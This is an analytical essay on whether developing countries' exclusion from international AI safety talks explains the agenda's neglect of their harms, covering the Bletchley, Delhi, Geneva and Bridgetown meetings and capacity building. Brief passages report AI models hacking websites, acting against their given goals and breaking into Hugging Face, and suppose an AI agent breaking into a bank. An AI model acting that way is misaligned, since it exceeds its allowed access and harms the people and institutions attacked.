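Dictatorship is the exception in the middle column because the danger would come from the country's own government, so a lack of influence over California is no excuse for inaction. Judges, legislators and voters are best placed to prevent it, since a government that wants the surveillance won't limit itself.

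Preparation is most practical for cyberattacks, which could accompany several of these dangers. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national response teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, and an improved one in Rwanda. In Ghana, where the Bank helped to set up a national team and a cyber security authority, people have used the contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times, according to eTrade for all's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Developing Countries*. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the team stopped.

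Preparation of this kind may also pay for itself. Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav (2026), in *Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness?*, compare growth across industries and suggest that spending on digital infrastructure may bring larger and more durable gains where cybersecurity is effective. The effect was slightly larger in high-income countries, so poorer countries can expect a somewhat smaller benefit. Even so, the prospect of these gains would give a government that puts capacity first a reason to pay for a response team.

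## Does absence from the talks explain why the safety agenda ignores these countries?

The exclusion argument is a claim about cause. Developing countries could be missing from the talks, and the agenda could ignore them, without one fact explaining the other. Taken together, the points that supporters of the argument make form a loop:

1. A country has no place in the talks where governments and companies decide which AI risks matter.
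2. Nobody keeps a record of the harm that AI does there.
3. The agenda leaves that harm out.
4. Officials in the country conclude that AI safety has little to do with them.
5. They make no effort to join the next talks.

If the safety agenda ignores these countries because they are absent from the talks, then the capacity-first argument arises partly from their exclusion. A minister who calls safety a rich country's worry would be describing the agenda accurately but would be wrong about the risks at home. Inviting these countries to the talks would begin to correct both the agenda and the minister's view of those risks. If something else keeps their harms off the agenda, an invitation would change much less.

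### Who had a seat

Ten of the 28 countries that signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023 were low- or middle-income: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey and Ukraine. There are about 130 such countries, and Britain, which chose the guests, did not invite most of the others.

Fewer developing countries took part as the work became more technical. At Seoul six months later, nine of the 27 countries whose ministers signed a statement were developing countries. But the ten countries that agreed there to connect their scientific work on safety were all high-income.

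The international network of safety institutes that grew out of that agreement first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was its only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in Delhi in February 2026 that it was also the only member from the Global South. That still seems to be true. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published in July 2026, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and no others appear to have joined since.

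The claim depends on defining the Global South by income. Singapore is rich but belongs to the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. India, which announced its own safety institute in 2025 and hosted the 2026 summit, isn't a member of the network.

The most quoted figure on participation is that 118 countries are outside the main international initiatives on AI governance. It usually reaches readers through UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), though UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) credits it to an advisory body that the UN secretary-general set up. The advisory body counted which countries were party to each of seven initiatives:

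- the OECD's recommendation on AI (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- the G7's Hiroshima Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Declaration (2024)
- the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights (2024)

Only two of these came out of safety summits. The OECD, the G20, the G7 and the Council of Europe chose most of their members by wealth, economic size or geography, long before they discussed AI. Malawi's absence from the G7 is no evidence that anyone kept it out of talks on AI safety. The figure is better evidence that poor countries lack seats in international bodies generally.

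UNCTAD's policy brief *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025) counts 118 countries that are not part of the major AI governance initiatives run outside the UN. An UNCTAD web page calls the same countries "absent from major AI governance discussions". That is a much stronger claim, because every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024.

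The count is also out of date. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, including Ethiopia, which had not been at Bletchley. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) gives the organization's purpose as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

### Who records the harm

Chinasa Okolo's complaint that incident databases barely cover Africa is the main evidence that AI harms there go unrecorded. According to Digital Watch, she told the Delhi panel that African governments therefore lack the evidence they need to write suitable rules and hold anyone responsible.

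The best-known databases rely heavily on news reports. A case usually enters one only if the victim realises that software was involved, a journalist writes about it, and the story appears in a language the database covers. Suppose AI harms 1,000 people in each of two countries, and 5 percent of the cases reach the press in one country but only 0.1 percent in the other. The first country will have 50 entries and the second will have one, so anyone who relies on the database will think the problem is 50 times as bad in the first.

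Missing records could therefore keep real harms off the agenda. But there is little reason to think the records are missing because these countries are absent from the talks. No summit runs the databases, and a country doesn't need a seat in the international network to report a case. Weak local media and underfunded regulators are more likely causes, and a capacity-first supporter could fairly call both shortages of capacity.

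Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have been in the talks since 2023. If attendance helped to get harms recorded, the databases should cover these countries better than they cover Zambia or Senegal, after allowing for how much people use AI in each country. Okolo gave no figures by country, but anyone could easily make the comparison because the main databases are public.

Some researchers are trying to fill the gap without waiting for a place in the talks. At another Delhi session, which Digital Watch also recorded, research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. One of its first projects is a classification of gender-related harms, which its members want to use in a better incident database. A shared database would also help countries that already keep records, because no single country or company is likely to see enough incidents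 to identify every emerging pattern, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### Does the agenda leave these harms out?

The official agenda has more room for African harms than its critics suggest. Segun and colleagues describe the risks that AI poses in Africa using the categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Fake audio at election time fits under malicious use, and dependence on foreign cloud companies can go under systemic risks. Segun and colleagues still conclude that nobody has meaningfully included African views in the global debate. So the categories are less of a problem than the fact that few people with the money to study these harms do so.

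The omission is clearer in what safety institutes test. Swahili was the only African language among the ten in the institutes' joint test of safeguards. Kenya's membership in their network probably helped to get it included, which is the best evidence that membership makes a difference. But the institutes also tested Telugu, although India wasn't a member, so a language can get attention even if the country where most of its speakers live doesn't belong to the network. Tanzania also benefits from the Swahili results without being a member.

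Some of the apparent neglect comes from vocabulary. In Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". Latin American bills deal with bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight, so their drafters may be working on AI safety without using the term. However, Levy Daniel found most of the bills vague about what companies must do.

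Craig Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies who served on the UN advisory body, wants a definition of AI safety wide enough to include control over local data, economic resilience and the environment. These concerns fit the Caribbean, where automation threatens call centres and storms cut off power. But a wider definition also makes it easier to show that any agenda leaves something out. A body that tests models can't do much about power cuts, so its failure to address them isn't good evidence of exclusion.

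### Do officials lose interest and stay away?

Iluobe and Selvan's ratings of African AI strategies allow a rough check. The three African countries that signed at Bletchley (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were all rated Medium-High or High on safety. Of the ten other countries whose strategies they rated, only Morocco, Ethiopia and Ghana were rated that highly. This is what we would expect if attendance made officials take safety more seriously.

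The same pattern would also appear if Britain invited countries that were already active on AI. Rwanda's cabinet approved its AI policy in April 2023, before Britain announced the Bletchley summit, so Rwanda's interest can't have come from attending. Morocco, the African country most vocal about advanced AI, didn't attend. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the matter.

Events in 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that absent countries lose interest. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN General Assembly's debate in September, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, the Reuters report in The Straits Times that includes his figures, also quotes Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who objects to developing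 countries being "mere recipients" of standards they had too little part in shaping. Congo wasn't at Bletchley, and its absence seems to have annoyed its government rather than made it indifferent.

Some of these governments also want action on frontier models. William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Turkey's foreign minister joined a statement on 21 September that asked companies to test advanced systems before release and let independent evaluators examine them. The signatories also want common standards and a possible global institution for frontier AI (Radio Generation, *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards*, 2026). South Africa had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. But most developing countries have not joined the new statement, and a delegation may mention AI at the UN because it wants investment.

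The weakest step in the loop is therefore the last one, in which poor countries stay out because they think safety is irrelevant. They do stay outside the technical work, but mostly because nobody invites them or they have no institute to send, and that belief seems only rarely to be the reason.

### Other explanations for the neglect

Perhaps the safety agenda depends on who builds the systems. Thigo expressed this view in Delhi when he said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies." On this account, Malawi and Portugal both get little attention because neither has a frontier developer. According to UNCTAD, companies worldwide spent more than 340 billion dollars on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence spent 1.5 billion. It adds that companies have some reason to cooperate with governments in large markets but much less reason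 to do so in small ones.

Orembo notes that even the safety institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with the companies that make frontier models for access to them. She also reports that Costa Rica's science minister told the Geneva dialogue that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about risk. An institute with early access to a powerful model will naturally study that model and spend less time on the lending software of a bank in Lusaka.

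The network's history fits this explanation fairly well. It had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch, but its priorities changed. Britain took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. That December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kenya's presence can't explain the shift in priorities, but the preferences of the American and British governments might. The new name is only weak evidence of what the institutes test, though. Alliances also seem to matter, since China builds some of the most capable models and isn't a member.

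Funders could also be responsible for the agenda's neglect of these countries. Much of the private money for research on catastrophic AI risk has come from American donors, who may have chosen those risks before any government held a summit. But rich countries also pay for work on the harms that critics want on the agenda. The Canadian and British governments fund AI4D, a programme on AI for development in Africa and elsewhere. According to AI4D (2026), the 40 members that the General Assembly appointed to the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 included experts from the programme's network. The panel's preliminary report then found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. These experts may have influenced that finding, but the panel could have reached it without them.

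The remaining explanation, and the hardest for critics of the capacity-first argument to accept, is that AI may do less harm in countries that use less of it. If each user ran the same risk, the World Bank's estimates of ChatGPT use would imply about 34 times as many cases of harm in a high-income country as in a low-income one with the same number of internet users. Some countries also face greater dangers than AI. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, said in the Brookings webinar that the safety movement fears "digital gods" while the sea rises around Pacific islands. He was criticizing the movement, but his point also supports officials in Tuvalu who give AI risk a low priority.

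Low use doesn't explain the neglect of Southeast Asia. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the same webinar that scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people and cost Americans billions of dollars a year. AI can clone voices and write messages for the scammers. The institutes' agenda already includes the misuse of AI for cybercrime, which is severe in Southeast Asia, yet Singapore is the region's only member of the network. Kraprayoon wants evaluators to use local knowledge of how these criminals work, which they are unlikely to get from London or San Francisco.

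The table sets out what one would expect to see under each explanation.

| Why the agenda neglects a country | What to expect if this is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It was absent from the talks | The agenda covers more of its harms after it joins | The institutes tested Swahili, but also Telugu |
| It builds no frontier models | Rich countries that build none get little attention either, and priorities move with the builders' governments | The network changed its name but not its members |
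| Funders care about other risks | Topics follow grants, whoever attends | Rich countries' money goes to both kinds of work |
| AI does less harm there | The gap disappears once researchers count harm per user | Nobody has comparable records |

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking patients, borrowers and benefit claimants in Malawi, Kenya and Canada the same questions about harm from AI, instead of waiting for newspapers to find cases. If harm per user were similar or higher in Malawi, low severity could not justify leaving Malawians out.

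Researchers could test the effect of a seat by comparing Kenya with Ghana, which had the same safety rating for its strategy but isn't in the network. They would check how often institutes' tests, incident databases and safety reports covered each country before and after November 2024. One pair of countries would not be conclusive, and Kenya was already more prominent in these talks than Ghana. The comparison would be much more useful if several more developing countries joined the network. Researchers could also test the influence of funders by comparing grants with published research year by year.

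Until someone does this work, the most likely answer is that there are several causes. Where frontier models are built best explains why the agenda concentrates on them, while weak institutions best explain the missing records. Absence from the talks probably matters most for details such as which languages the institutes test, which can determine whether a safeguard works for a particular group of people.

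### "Inclusion without capacity is ceremonial"

Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, complicated both sides' case in September 2026 when he said that most states can't assess a frontier model and won't be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial." He was speaking at a discussion on AI governance during the UN General Assembly, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press.

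He described the global conversation as taking place in two rooms. Leading companies discuss safety standards in one, and the governments competing over the technology negotiate in the other. The countries that will use the models, depend on them and suffer when they fail are outside both rooms. He told those countries not to simply trust that systems developed elsewhere would work safely for them. He called pacing the frontier "the right instinct" but objected to a few companies and countries setting the pace.

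Much of this supports the exclusion argument. Nsengiyumva thinks the people who build the technology have too much say over how to judge it, and that the rest of the world suffers for their mistakes. But he doubts the argument's most obvious remedy, more seats at the talks. Rwanda has had a seat since Bletchley, and he evidently doesn't think that was enough. Kenya's limited role in the joint test of safeguards also suggests that a seat doesn't guarantee much influence. Orembo agrees with Nsengiyumva, and argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce evidence about safety in African conditions.

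Much of the speech also fits the capacity-first argument. Nsengiyumva accepts that a government without engineers achieves little by attending safety meetings. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in the same week he named computing power and energy as Rwanda's biggest constraints. But he disagrees with capacity-first supporters about the order of work. Part of the capacity he wants is the capacity to test systems, and he wants governments to know whether a system is safe and who is responsible for its failures before they use it.

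Countries without technical capacity can still contribute to the talks, so "ceremonial" is too strong. The small island states that campaigned for the 1.5-degree goal had few climate scientists of their own and relied partly on outside experts. A delegate who can't test a model can still report that a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice, or ask why nobody has tested it in Hausa. Technical capacity makes such interventions harder to dismiss.

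Nsengiyumva also said that Rwanda's National AI Agency is ready to host shared AI testing for the region and to help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems themselves. Hosting the testing would also build Rwanda's own capacity, because the equipment and many of the specialists would be in Kigali. A government that cared only about growth would therefore have reason to make the same offer.

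Rwanda approved the agency only in June 2026, and Whitehead gives no budget for it. Politics may also limit who uses it. Congo and Rwanda are still trying to end the conflict in eastern Congo, so a Congolese ministry might hesitate to have its systems tested in Kigali. Rwanda will at least be able to promote the idea in 2027, when it chairs the 134-member G77 and China, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

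Access to the models could be the harder problem. Testers in Kigali could start on downloadable models as soon as they had the computing power. But they would need the developer's permission, as the British and American institutes do, to examine a closed model before its release. KT Press mentions no company that has promised it.

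## What changed when developing countries joined or hosted the talks?

If the exclusion argument is right, the safety agenda should change once developing countries help to set it, with more attention to harms that the Bletchley summit passed over, such as safeguards that fail in local languages. Three meetings in 2026 allow a partial test. India hosted the main AI summit in Delhi in February, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety itself in Bridgetown on 23 November. It also matters whether delegates kept the frontier risks that Bletchley did cover on the agenda or dropped them to make room for new subjects.

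### Delhi made safety one theme of seven

India's government set the Delhi summit's agenda and turned it towards development. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. Of the seven principles in the closing declaration, only the one on trustworthy AI deals directly with safety. The others concern skills, wider access, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. Investors also promised more than $250 billion for AI infrastructure, and venture capital firms pledged about $20 billion.

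On safety, the endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems and looked to "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions to provide it. They proposed a voluntary, non-binding Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could adapt to its needs. They also called good infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites for deploying AI". This is the least controversial form of the capacity-first argument, since a clinic needs a connection before it can use an online chatbot, but it doesn't show that a country needs one before it can deal with AI's risks.

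Leading foreign and Indian developers made two voluntary commitments at the summit. They agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, mainly to help governments make policy on jobs and skills, and to do more to test their models in different languages and cultural settings.

The commitment on testing comes closest to addressing the exclusion argument. A developer that tested in Swahili before release could find weak safeguards like those the safety institutes found in their joint test. But a company could keep its promise by checking that its model answers school questions well in Telugu, without checking whether it refuses harmful requests. Companies also choose which languages to test, and they will probably leave most out, since Natasha Crampton warned at the same summit that full coverage would mean thousands of languages.

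Sharing usage data, which looks like an economic measure, could also help with safety. If researchers found 40 cases of harmful medical advice from chatbots in Malawi and 40 in Canada, the two countries would look equally safe. But if 200,000 Malawians and 4 million Canadians had used chatbots for medical advice, the risk per user would be 20 times as high in Malawi. Companies hold the best figures on use. Somebody would still have to find the harmful cases, which the companies didn't promise to look for.

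Supporters of the Delhi summit point to its broad participation. The declaration had 88 endorsers by 21 February, about three times as many as the Bletchley Declaration. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the Delhi declaration, as did China. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, praised India for organising the first AI summit in the Global South and said that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires".

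Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public. The best evidence for the charge that Delhi diluted safety is the comparison with Seoul, where sixteen companies promised in 2024 to define the level of risk at which they would not release a model. Neither Delhi commitment would stop a release, because a company could keep both by sharing its usage data and testing in ten languages, however dangerous its next model was. One observer quoted in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) was more positive, saying that the most important thing was that there were "any commitments at all".

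The charge accurately describes the text but is less fair to India. The companies' Seoul promises still stood after Delhi, so the weaker new commitments did not replace the stronger ones. The emphasis had also begun to shift a year earlier, when a rich country, France, hosted the talks, although India co-chaired them. Safety research was also part of the Delhi summit outside the declaration, including at the session where researchers launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

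### Geneva let every government in

The UN General Assembly created the Geneva dialogue, so no host could choose the guests. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, as Uruguay noted in a statement for the Group of 77 (2026). More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

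Guterres said in November that 111 of these countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That can't be literally true. The UN has 193 members, and nearly all of the 88 endorsers of the Delhi declaration were countries, so fewer than 111 members can have stayed out of the Delhi talks. He may have meant the main governance initiatives outside the UN; UNCTAD gives a similar figure of 118 countries absent from those. If so, about two-thirds of the delegations at Geneva were new to formal talks on governing AI, which would still be a large change from Bletchley.

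The organisers spent six months asking people what the dialogue should cover and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU (2026).

This result counts against the exclusion argument. If officials neglected safety only because others had written the agenda, they could have used an open consultation to ask for a different kind of safety. As a group, they asked for capacity instead. The consultation is better evidence of what governments want than a few speeches by prime ministers. But the ranking combines responses from rich and poor governments, and governments chose whether to respond. It is also unclear what each of them meant by capacity, which can include the staff and tools to test AI systems.

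Some speakers at Geneva said that developing countries also lack the capacity to oversee AI. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called this lack "one of the least-discussed AI divides". eTrade for all, which reports her remark, says that developing countries need help with evaluations, incident reporting and standards for what governments buy. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It also says that most of these countries lack the ability to govern AI.

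Safety therefore had a broad meaning at Geneva. Guterres named it first among four priorities, followed by red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD (2026). GDN Online reports that he also wanted harmonised rules to put children's safety first. CADE's list of recurring themes includes human rights, children, infrastructure and the divide between countries. It doesn't include loss of control over advanced AI, though the list is selective. The mandate left out military uses, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, so delegates couldn't properly discuss the autonomous weapons that worry many of them.

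In a joint statement to the dialogue, two coalitions of civil society groups from the Global South, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wrote that AI had strengthened "the neocolonial structures of development". They blamed a handful of American and Chinese corporations that, by their figure, control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity (CADE, 2026). Iluobe and Selvan would class this concentration of power as a structural risk, the kind that they found African governments rarely discuss. The open meeting made room for the subject, but here it was activists who pressed it.

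The main product of the Geneva talks was the co-chairs' summary, which records the discussion and is not binding. Governments did not negotiate a treaty there and had not planned to.

### Costa Rica, Pakistan and South Africa

In Geneva, Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Rules are interoperable when officials in one country can use results from another without the two countries needing the same law. At present, a Kenyan regulator might classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk while an Indian regulator classifies and tests it differently, so neither learns much from the other. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages.

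The proposal suits countries with few specialists, because it would let them reuse other people's work. Compatible incident reports would also help with the missing records that Chinasa Okolo complained about in Delhi. But Chatham House describes these measures as technical and "not overtly political", which seems too optimistic about risk categories. These would be much harder to agree on than the format of an incident report, because much of the disagreement between the two sides of this debate is over whether an unfair welfare system belongs in the same category as a model that helps with cyberattacks.

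Pakistan's government wants humans to keep control of AI and poorer countries to have a share in it. Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister and deputy prime minister, said so in September, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He welcomed the UN dialogue, warned about misinformation and cyberattacks, and backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI. Pakistan's concern about human control extends to weapons, and it called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013.

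South Africa went further on frontier models when President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Norwegian and Finnish call of 21 September for control of those models. The call combines frontier safety with capacity. Its signatories want testing before release, and they want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

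Dar and Ramaphosa took these positions more than two months after the Geneva dialogue. In between, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The two men may have been reacting more to that news than to anything they heard in Geneva.

### Bridgetown was a safety summit

The Bridgetown meeting was the first of the three to have AI safety as its subject. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who helped organise it, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* what had prompted it. He pointed to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. Frontier risk was therefore the reason for the summit, although Barbados builds no frontier models.

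Gill said that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions, and he hoped the summit would draw attention to this "broader view". The organisers planned two roundtables. One was on managing risk across borders, including evaluations, lessons from incidents and national capacity. The other was on access, inclusion and the representation of languages and cultures.

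At the roundtable on access, Noura Al Kaabi, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, used the word "safety" very broadly. She applied it to AI lessons in schools, a language model for the Emirati dialect, and satellite images that reveal threats to heritage sites, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The dialect model has some connection to safety, because a model that understands a dialect may make fewer dangerous mistakes in it. The heritage project uses AI to protect monuments, which is a good cause but a different subject from AI safety.

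Barbados and the UN closed the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. They urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted stronger institutions to handle AI risks, support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, and shared regional pools of graphics processors. The call on AI safety thus included a request for capacity funding, and the shared processors could serve local developers as well as testers.

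Guterres used the occasion to ask for a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. He said he didn't want every country to follow the same model (WAM, 2026). Gill described the framework as a way for governments to reach a shared understanding of which risks to tackle first and how, whether they host a frontier developer or only use what others make. For the risks that remain, he suggested insurance schemes, or national preparations that assume some failures will happen.

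Accounts of the timetable vary slightly. Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to allAfrica, while Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop it within a year. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report quoting him via the news agency AFP, also says he asked for a framework in the coming year. Starting talks within a year would be much easier than completing a framework in that time.

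Nothing that came out of Bridgetown is binding. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung describes the call as a political appeal by the hosts without firm funding, and notes that the call names no donors for the capacity fund Guterres proposed. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

A few days before the summit, Gill expected about 150 participants, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, while the UN's advance information forecast more than 250. Gill also said that 17 states and 10 AI developers supported a separate call by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In his video message to the summit, Macron put its support at 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders". The Norwegian and Finnish call had 22 signatories at its launch, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. By late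 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it.

### Who pays, and who can switch it off

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the summit's most specific demands. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed that when a frontier company's AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, the company should pay for it. She also agreed that her government needs a "kill switch" so that it can block a company's models in an emergency. She said the right to stop "has to be a condition of the sale".

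Mottley's kill switch is a buyer's right to stop using an AI system. In debates about frontier models, the term usually means a way to shut a dangerous model down everywhere, which is much less realistic for a country of fewer than 300,000 people. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a ministry can block the connection in minutes, but keeping a hospital running afterwards is harder. A government can safely use the switch only if its staff can go back to paper or to another system, so the contractual right is of little use without a rehearsed backup.

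The switch would also not stop a model that Barbados had never bought. The demand for payment matters when an agent that attacks a bank in Bridgetown belongs to a company with no customers on the island. The bank would have no contract with the company, so Barbados would need a law that makes developers liable for what their agents do. It would then have to prove whose agent did the damage and enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in the country. Clear records of what each agent did would make the proof easier, but the company would probably hold them.

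Small states already depend on AI models that someone else can shut off, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June showed. Mottley's condition wouldn't have prevented that, because it only protects buyers who want to stop using a model. A contract could also require notice and a replacement, though a supplier under orders from its own government might not be able to honour it.

Suppliers could refuse Barbados's terms because they would lose very little by leaving. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community could ask for the same terms together, so that suppliers would lose more by refusing. Macron wants to use a much larger market in a similar way, by making access conditional on agreement to the principles of his call. Mottley admitted that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", and said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could limit the concentration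 of power.

She also called for immediate investment in local infrastructure, data and training, and for countries to develop AI locally, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. In her account, Barbados needs its own capacity partly so that it can refuse bad terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI, so his advice deserves some caution.

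### Did the agenda widen, or did capacity replace safety?

The table compares what each meeting did with frontier risks and with harm in the places where people use AI. Its judgements are rough.

| | Delhi | Geneva | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | India | UN members, with El Salvador and Estonia as chairs | Barbados and the UN |
| Frontier risks | Little new | Some, through red lines | Central |
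| Local harms | Testing in more languages | Children, rights and weak oversight | Local testing, languages and payment for harm |
| Outcome | Voluntary declaration and two company commitments | Co-chairs' summary | Hosts' call to action |

Delhi came closest to replacing the safety agenda. Its declaration and company commitments covered access and growth far more than dangerous models, and nothing agreed there matched the Seoul commitments on frontier risk. Geneva widened the agenda to so many subjects that a government could attend for infrastructure and ignore the rest. Bridgetown was the clearest case of widening, because the meeting was called to discuss frontier models and Mottley and Guterres still gave time to local languages, weak institutions and the rights of buyers.

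The agenda did widen, and the evidence that other subjects replaced safety comes mostly from Delhi. This supports the exclusion argument's prediction that including developing countries would change what is discussed. It gives little support to the stronger hope that their presence will change what companies do. The companies' only new commitments at the three meetings were the voluntary ones at Delhi, and Rwanda's prime minister had good reason to call inclusion without capacity "ceremonial".

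Three meetings can't show that the presence of developing countries caused the change. Governments of every kind were becoming worried about AI at the time. Gill counted 135 countries that mentioned it in the General Assembly debate of September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. A safety summit in London in November 2026 might have sounded much like the one in Bridgetown. The meetings also had different purposes. India wanted investment and broad support, the UN had to accommodate every member, and Barbados invited people to discuss safety. Any of these aims could explain the emphasis, whatever the host's income.

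Not all the hosts were developing countries. The World Bank classes India as lower-middle-income, but it classes Barbados as high-income, along with Switzerland, where the Geneva dialogue took place. Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77, and Costa Rica are also high-income. These governments share some of the interests of poorer ones, especially where their markets are too small to give them bargaining power, but they have better-paid civil servants and more reliable electricity. A government in Niger or Chad might have set different priorities, and no summit in the Bletchley series has yet taken place in a low-income country.

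Meetings planned for 2027 will allow a better comparison. The General Assembly's second dialogue takes place in New York in May, Switzerland hosts the next summit in the Bletchley series in June, and Britain hosts the G20 in Manchester in December. The Swiss summit will be the most useful comparison because it belongs to the same series as the Delhi summit and has a rich host. If its organisers drop multilingual testing, that would suggest India's role as host mattered. If they keep it and also ask companies whether they kept their Delhi promises, the change India introduced will have outlasted its turn as host.

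## How could capacity building be framed so that it includes safety?

As a group, the governments that answered the Geneva consultation put capacity building first. Safety work will probably reach many of them only as part of a capacity programme, and whoever designs the programme will need a reason to include it. That reason affects what the programme funds. Advocates offer four: safety helps people adopt AI, it makes a country less dependent on its suppliers, it prevents harms that people already suffer, or it can follow once people have access to the technology.

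### Safety helps people adopt AI

In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (2025), Joanna Wiaterek, co-founder of the Centre for AI Security and Access, and Jared Perlo, a policy analyst at a French AI safety centre, call the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy". They argue that people adopt AI if they trust it, and that this trust depends on safeguards suited to local conditions. They add that laws, trained staff and a culture of safety help a country build a lasting AI industry.

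Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, draw their evidence from older technologies. They use the Philippines' nuclear plant at Bataan, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, to show what happens when planners ignore local risks, such as a shortage of engineers or a vulnerable environment. They contrast Bataan with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes safety standards in its training and infrastructure programmes.

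Bataan supports only part of this. Critics objected to the site, which is near a volcano, but the project also had a corruption scandal. A new government abandoned the plant in 1986, after Ferdinand Marcos fell from power and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Brazil and South Korea opened plants with similar reactors in the 1980s and ran them for decades. Someone who puts capacity first could therefore say that fears about safety left Filipinos with a large debt and no electricity from the plant. Either way, the Philippines would have done better to settle the safety questions before it paid for the plant.

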